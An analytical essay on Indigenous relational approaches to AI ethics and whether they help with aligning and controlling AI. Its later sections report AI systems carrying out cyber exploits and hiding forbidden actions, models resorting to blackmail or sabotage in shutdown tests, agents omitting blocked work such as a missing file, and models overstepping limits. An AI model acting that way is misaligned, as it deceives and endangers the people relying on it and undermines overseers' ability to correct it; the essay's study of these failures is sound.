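
Birhane and van Dijk accept the label "anthropocentric" and say that human welfare is their point. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, attacks that starting point, mainly as it appears in Bryson's work. Estrada uses "human supremacy", a term from animal advocacy chosen to recall white supremacy, for the view that public policy should systematically favour human interests. Estrada worries about sorting agents by type. Powerful people have repeatedly used the category of "the human" to exclude others, even though appeals to it sound inclusive, and the AI policies that invoke it do not specify who belongs to it.

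Estrada also disputes an assumption in Bryson's early work that concern for machines takes away from concern for people. He says it is an open empirical question whether empathy with machines makes a society more or less stable. Some people object that machines cannot matter morally because they cannot suffer. Estrada points out that environmentalists have long valued soil, water and air, which cannot suffer either.

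The history is a good reason to be careful about who counts as human. It does not show that machines should count too, since a society could correct its exclusions by including every person without including machines. Kite's argument about slavery does not show this either. Estrada's environmental example supports her position more than his, because soil and water matter to the living communities that depend on them. The land around a mine matters in the same way, but it is much less obvious that a chatbot does.

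In practice, Estrada's position is fairly close to Kite's. He endorses guidelines under which a bot is an extension of its creator's will, so responsibility stays with the developer. But he does not cite the 2018 essay, and his brief reference to First Nations philosophy relies on a paper by Pierotti and Wildcat.

### A river in New Zealand

Writers on robot rights often mention New Zealand's Whanganui River, which Parliament made a legal person in 2017. In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) lists it with the Ganges in India and the Atrato in Colombia as evidence that nonhumans can hold rights. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes it as a legal person with rights and duties similar to those of "the tribe that owns it". The 2018 essay does not use the example.

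The wording of the law makes the comparison difficult. Inframethodology's 2022 blog post *I Am the Text. The Text is Me* points out that the legal person is Te Awa Tupua, which is more than the watercourse marked on maps as the Whanganui. The Act defines it as an indivisible, living whole from the mountains to the sea, with all its physical and metaphysical elements. Its values include the saying "I am the River and the River is me", and the river's tribes have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility for its health. An office called Te Pou Tupua acts as its "human face".

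On this reading, Parliament used something like a trust or a company to recognise a people's existing tie to one particular river. Chris Finlayson, who negotiated the settlement, said the arrangement was no stranger than either of those. "Owns" describes such a tie poorly, and no people has a comparable tie to a robot that a company designed recently and sells everywhere.

The post's scholarship disappointed Gellers, and its writer later acknowledged that some legal scholars see more novelty in the settlement. The river's status shows that a legal person need not be human, as the status of companies already did, but it doesn't follow that a robot should become one. According to Pluralistic's *Rights for robots*, the most common opponent in a rights-of-nature case is a corporation, itself a legal person. A robot with legal personality would probably be on the corporation's side, since a company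 would usually have made or owned it.

Gellers cites the 2018 essay for the Cree "circle of kinship" when he discusses kinship as a possible ground for moral or legal status. He cites an article by David Posthumus on nineteenth-century belief for the Lakota view, including the importance of a thing's raw materials. Kite drew on the same article, but Gellers does not credit her here. He also uses kinship to work out which machines might qualify for rights, whereas Kite uses it to work out what people owe.

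### Kinship and mass production

Kite's approach is hard to apply to commercial AI models because they aren't tied to one place. Lewis and colleagues describe kin networks anchored in specific territories, and write that "the prime context is place". A company can copy a model's files to data centres in several countries. Users seldom know which machine is answering them, and two people who call the model a relative may be dealing with different copies.

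Being manufactured doesn't in itself rule a machine out as kin. Pechawis notes that a record player is animate in Cree, though a radio is not. People can also be kin to something that isn't a single individual. In Arista's Hawaiian story, they are related to taro, which grows in many fields. But few people have a history with a chatbot like the one Hawaiians have with taro, which they have lived with on their own land for generations. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a food made from taro, is on the table.

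Lewis and colleagues quote the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who asks where AI's country is, if it has one. They reply that its present country excludes many ways of thinking, a criticism of the industry that doesn't name a place. Kite looks for the place in the hardware. In the talk that ArtReview quotes, she calls computers "animate stones which emerge from a specific place", where humans and non-humans already have relations with one another.

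This works well for one computer whose parts somebody has traced. A large model depends on parts from many places, and a typical user has no particular tie to any of them. The duties to those places remain, but they look more like duties to strangers at the other end of a supply chain than like kinship, and the company that buys the hardware is better able to meet them than the user. A model that a community trained on its own data and ran on its own machines would come much closer to what the essay describes. Lewis and colleagues say they do not know whether their frameworks can scale into general guidelines.

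### Deciding what to do

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are the philosophers whose view looks most like Kite's. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, argue against what they call the properties approach, which has three steps:

1. A certain property, such as sentience, is sufficient for moral status.
2. This entity has that property.
3. Therefore this entity has moral status.

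They think people first respond to a being when they meet it, and afterwards credit it with the properties that would justify their response. Its moral status therefore depends on its relationship to them.

Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, objects that Gunkel's version of this account cannot guide people's actions. One of Barrow's examples is Jibo, a robot sold as a companion for families. If Jibo's status comes from its family's relationship with it, the theory gives a stranger no reason to treat it well. Another is Boomer, a military robot that soldiers gave a funeral and two medals. Someone who did not share their history with Boomer could regard it as one of many identical machines, and the theory provides no way to decide who would be right. Barrow adds that Gunkel's account stays human-centred despite his intentions, because a human always judges whether the relationship counts.

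Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the general charge of relativism without mentioning Barrow. They argue that once a community has established an entity's moral status, that status is a social fact that individuals cannot decide for themselves. This deals with the stranger who mistreats Jibo, at least if the stranger belongs to the same community, but it is less helpful when two communities disagree.

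Kite can give Barrow a firmer reply, because she does not think a being's status depends on how anyone responds to it. She holds that non-humans have spirits that "do not come from us or our imaginings", so a stone would be an ancestor even if the person holding it felt nothing. She also has inherited rules for how to act. A writer for NYU ITP quotes her on the seven sacred rites and seven sacred virtues, passed on by Lakota elders, that guide people in doing things in a "good way".

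Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's use of the essay makes this difference easy to miss. They say that Gunkel's 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot* draws on Indigenous traditions of kinship with machines, citing the 2018 essay as the example. Yet they describe the moral status of an AI as a socially constructed recognition, which is not how Kite thinks of spirits. Both views let people behave well towards a being without first proving that it is sentient. But on Kite's view a whole community could be mistaken about what a being is, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh leave much less room for such a mistake.

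Protocol also has limits as a guide. Lakota people have inherited protocols for making a human relative and building a sweat lodge, but none for language models, so someone has to decide how to extend the old ones. Outsiders have no such inheritance. Different communities may also extend their protocols differently, so Barrow's problem of conflicting relationships would also arise between whole peoples.

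Barrow's complaint about human judges also applies here. Kite quotes Vine Deloria Jr., who wanted people to make covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". A company can train a machine to agree to almost anything, and the essay does not explain how to tell whether an agreement is the machine's own.

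## Does the approach help with controlling advanced AI?

Alignment researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, and they want people to be able to notice and correct systems that don't. The AI company Anthropic describes work on both goals in *Alignment*, a page about its alignment team. The team trains Anthropic's model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also tests models for unexpected behaviour and builds safeguards around them.

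The testing matters because training sometimes fails. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The 2018 essay by Lewis and colleagues contains no method for detecting or correcting such behaviour. They wrote about how people should treat machines and whose values go into them, and only a few of their points concern control.

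### What Kite means by control

Kite uses the phrase "epistemology of control", which she borrowed from Jim Cheney's 1989 article on environmental ethics, to describe the exploitation of humans and non-humans. She was not writing about alignment research, though the phrase can sound like a criticism of it. Controlling something to use it up is different from stopping it from hurting somebody, as parents do with small children. Kite also includes oversight in her 2020 plan.

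Kite's approach remains in some tension with alignment research. She quotes Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect involves "self-discipline by humans and their communities", so in her section the restraint falls on people, whereas alignment researchers restrain the machine and often test it by deceiving it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios in which a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds information it could use for blackmail. Such tests are hard to reconcile with Deloria's covenants on mutually agreeable terms. A person who shared Kite's view could still accept them but would have to justify the deception, whereas a researcher who sees the model as a product would not.

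Shutting a system down is less of a problem for Kite's approach. The last of her eleven questions is how to end the process ethically, and builders who plan for a machine's end should find it easier to switch the machine off. In the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper*, Kite also writes that makers and users must see an AI's scattered physical locations as real. Her reasons are ethical, but an operator also has to know which machines a system runs on in order to stop it.

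### Rogue machines and obedient ones

Pechawis, not Kite, discusses dangerous AI directly. He writes that he fears anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations, not "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", as in the *Terminator* films. The ones he fears would carry out social, economic and military strategies based on the values behind genocide and environmental collapse. He expects them to repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and less public accountability.

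Such a system could be perfectly aligned, doing exactly what its owners intended. Better alignment could even increase this danger, because an obedient system is more useful to a bad owner. Pechawis is therefore right to ask whose intentions count. His lack of concern about rogue systems is harder to defend now. The incidents that Lindsey reports are far less extreme than Skynet, but they show AI systems harming people in ways their developers did not want. A government could also deploy a system for bad purposes and then lose control of it.

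Pechawis proposes two remedies. The first is for Indigenous people to develop AI themselves, but he concedes that they make up about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so even at best they would produce a tiny fraction of the world's AI. The second is to welcome self-aware AIs into Indigenous languages and cultures. This means trying to persuade an AI only after somebody has built it. Pechawis also expects many of these AIs to have no contact with the general public, and the military ones he worries about would probably be among them.

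### Have safety researchers replied?

A search of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and the preprint server arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no safety researcher who discusses Kite or the 2018 essay, though such a discussion may exist. Some writers share a theme with her. The LessWrong post *So, AI is accelerating. Does humanity have a future* has a section headed "Control is wrong". *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) connects alignment research with stories about machines that look after people. Kite is more interested in what people owe to the machine and its materials.

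Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, come closer to Kite's approach. They argue that nobody can verify whether an AI is conscious, so regulators should assess the relationships people form with it. They also say that AI systems have bodies, which include data centres and energy grids, and make ecological accountability one of their four principles. But they name posthumanist theory, feminist ethics, research on embodied cognition and speculative fiction as their sources. Despite its title, the paper is about moral standing and harm to users, such as people who grow attached to companion chatbots.

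Indigenous writing does appear in this literature in other ways. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on anthropology and AI, cites Robin Wall Kimmerer's *Braiding Sweetgrass*, a book about Indigenous knowledge and plants, and an essay called "Toward thick alignment". This connection is thin and doesn't give engineers anything to build.

### A decolonial proposal from an engineer

The nearest technical proposal comes from Kush Varshney of IBM Research. Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that AI companies act like colonial powers when they treat their own ethics as universal and build it into closed models that other people cannot change. An instruction to be harmless sounds unobjectionable, but Varshney asks, "Harmless to whom?" The paper sets four requirements:

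1. Developers can adapt a model to the values of its users and to local regulations.
2. Those values come from the communities that will use the model, and nobody assumes that they are universal.
3. Communities can express values in forms other than commandments.
4. The technology is cheap and accessible enough for communities to use.

Varshney draws on Hindu philosophy, especially *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea that right conduct depends on context. A doctor can believe in telling the truth and still lie to protect a patient from shock.

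The main tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small correction to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If *W* is a grid of weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller grids. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction, in which *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, holds only 65,536. A community with little computing power could therefore train its own. In Varshney's design, communities store their corrections in an open library, and a separate program picks one or more for each request, based on the social context and what the user asked.

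Varshney cites neither the 2018 essay nor the 2020 position paper. Varshney mentions the Lakota phrase *mitákuye oyás'iŋ* ("all my relatives") once, in a list of relational ethics, and cites a 2020 paper by Suvradip Maitra for it. Varshney and Kite both distrust rules presented as universal. But Kite starts with the extraction of materials, which Varshney mostly leaves to earlier researchers.

The design has a serious weakness as a way of controlling advanced AI, because letting communities download a model and add their own values also lets anyone else remove its safety limits. Varshney notes that further training can undo existing alignment. He cites an argument that open models add negligible risk, and also calls it decolonial to dismantle "paternalistic" arguments for restriction. That position is harder to defend now that AI systems have carried out real cyber exploits than it was in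 2024.

Varshney also acknowledges that no benchmarks exist for harms specific to one context. A community would therefore struggle to tell whether its correction had worked as intended, which is the alignment problem on a smaller scale.

### Respect, trust and authority

People can respect an AI without trusting it, and trust it with a task without giving it authority over them. The abstract of *Can AIs Care About Us, and Should We Care About Them?* likewise lists the moral standing of machines separately from whether people can entrust them with ethical decisions. Lewis and colleagues clearly support respecting AI, but they offer much less support for trusting it or giving it authority.

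Kite comes closest to a claim about trust when she writes that "stones want to help". She is describing ancestors whom her family has known for a long time, and she does not conclude that a computer's minerals give it the same goodwill. Pechawis gives a good reason not to, since he expects AIs to differ profoundly from one another. His examples are a military AI that operates autonomous weapons and an AI that oversees the American electrical grid. Both could be kin on his view, but people can regard an AI as kin and still not trust it with some tasks.

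However, care can make a system more trustworthy. The University of British Columbia blog post *AI and relationships* summarises Ashley Cordes's chapter of the position paper, in which she counts a good "data diet" and security among an AI's needs. A developer who met these needs would use suitable, ethically sourced data and protect the system from breaches. This should make the system more reliable, but the developer would have to test it to be sure.

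The essay only hints at what authority AI might have over people. The language keeper Keith Goulet gave Pechawis the Cree word for an AI that is an older sister, and mentioned uncles and aunts, relatives to whom younger people often defer. Arista asks what kind of *mana* (here, life force or prestige) people might grant AI, and says that people can learn from AI. None of them says that an AI should make decisions for people.

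Two other chapters of the position paper explore the idea. In "Quartet", a boy wears three AIs as jewellery and talks to them constantly, but they only make suggestions. Michelle Lee Brown's virtual-reality project has an AI in the form of an elder eel, which decides whether a player may properly end a lesson. If the player quits anyway, the eel may not appear next time, and the player then has to rebuild the relationship. This is a clever way to teach manners in a work about Basque relations with eels, but a penalty for switching off an AI that ran a power grid would be dangerous.

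### The case of the missing file

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Neither OpenAI nor Kite has compared their methods on such a case, so this comparison uses a hypothetical example. A clinic asks an AI agent to summarise a patient's results from five files. One file is missing, and the agent summarises the other four without saying so.

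An alignment researcher would first measure the problem by giving the agent many tasks with something missing and counting how often it reported the gap. On its page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a comparable test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

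The researcher would then look for a cause, such as training that rewarded work for looking finished. Lindsey's team might inspect the model's internal activity for signs that it had detected the gap, since recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. After a fix, the researcher would test the model with different obstacles, such as an expired password. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. But this result in one product does not show that the model will omit less elsewhere.

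A team that followed Kite's procedure would start with the people affected, including the patient and the doctor who reads the summary. It would ask who knows enough to say what a proper summary contains, and how to make the process transparent to those affected and manage its continuing use ethically. It might require the agent to list every file it opened, or decide that a nurse should write the summary. It would also ask where the computer's materials came from.

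Testing is the main way to catch this fault. Kite's team could consult everyone and still miss it, because a summary of only four files can look complete, and the makers can be transparent only about a failure they have noticed. However, the researcher could eliminate the omissions without consulting a patient or asking whether the clinic should use an agent at all. Kite's questions help to decide what to test for and who should see the results.

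### Could a model learn a relational ethic?

Developers could also try to teach a model Kite's kind of ethics. Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence on how that might work, although they taught Anthropic's constitution, a statement of the values and character the company wants Claude to have. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like their tests for blackmail and sabotage. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and did better on a broader audit.

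In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of values they were trained on first. A company could therefore probably train a model to reason in terms of reciprocity.

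Stories would suit the 2018 essay well, because Arista describes the story of Hāloa as part of an "operating code" that shapes how Hawaiians see time and relationships. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used only partly address Varshney's complaint that companies always begin alignment with explicit instructions, because an AI wrote those stories to fit a written constitution.

It is less certain that the lesson would carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. A model might explain reciprocity well when asked about it but fail to apply it in routine work such as processing invoices.

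Lewis and colleagues tie knowledge to place and do not treat generalisation as good in itself, so they would not necessarily want a model's training to generalise. A model that applied Lakota protocol to users in Lagos and Oslo would have generalised well but ignored the tie between knowledge and place. It would do better to learn to find out whose protocol applies, and to ask when it does not know. Kutasov and colleagues did not test for this.

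The essay also says little about what a machine owes to people, though it describes what people owe to machines and stones. Someone would still have to work out the machine's obligations, including whether a good relative accepts correction. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a trained model facing decommissioning, which concludes that it should accept legitimate oversight even against its own preferences. A model that had learned only that it is kin, and that nobody may enslave it, might reach the opposite conclusion.

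### What is possible now?

In the position paper, Kite acknowledges that some of her proposals are not currently possible. Some, she writes, would become possible with investment in research, while others require "a radical change in the way technology companies are run" and a reversal of who gets paid when companies exploit resources. Kite (2023) repeated this assessment unchanged in *How to Build Anything Ethically*, the announcement of a talk at the University of Waterloo.

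The proposals that would help most with control depend on the radical change. A company that consulted everyone affected by a model before building it would work more slowly and might sometimes decide not to build it. That could reduce both the danger Pechawis fears and the danger of losing control. But a company that did this alone could fall behind its competitors, and Kite has no way to make them all comply. She does call for domestic and international regulation, because she regards computing as an extractive industry.

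Lewis and colleagues expect that turning their concepts into hardware requirements and software specifications will take a long time. Safety researchers may not have that long, and their own methods are incomplete too. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved, and that their techniques may become less effective as models grow more capable.

Lewis and colleagues admit that scale is a further problem. A small system that one community builds and runs, such as the Hawaiian language app Hua Kiʻi, does not need general guidelines. But people are unlikely to lose control of a language app, and the systems that do raise that concern have users all over the world.
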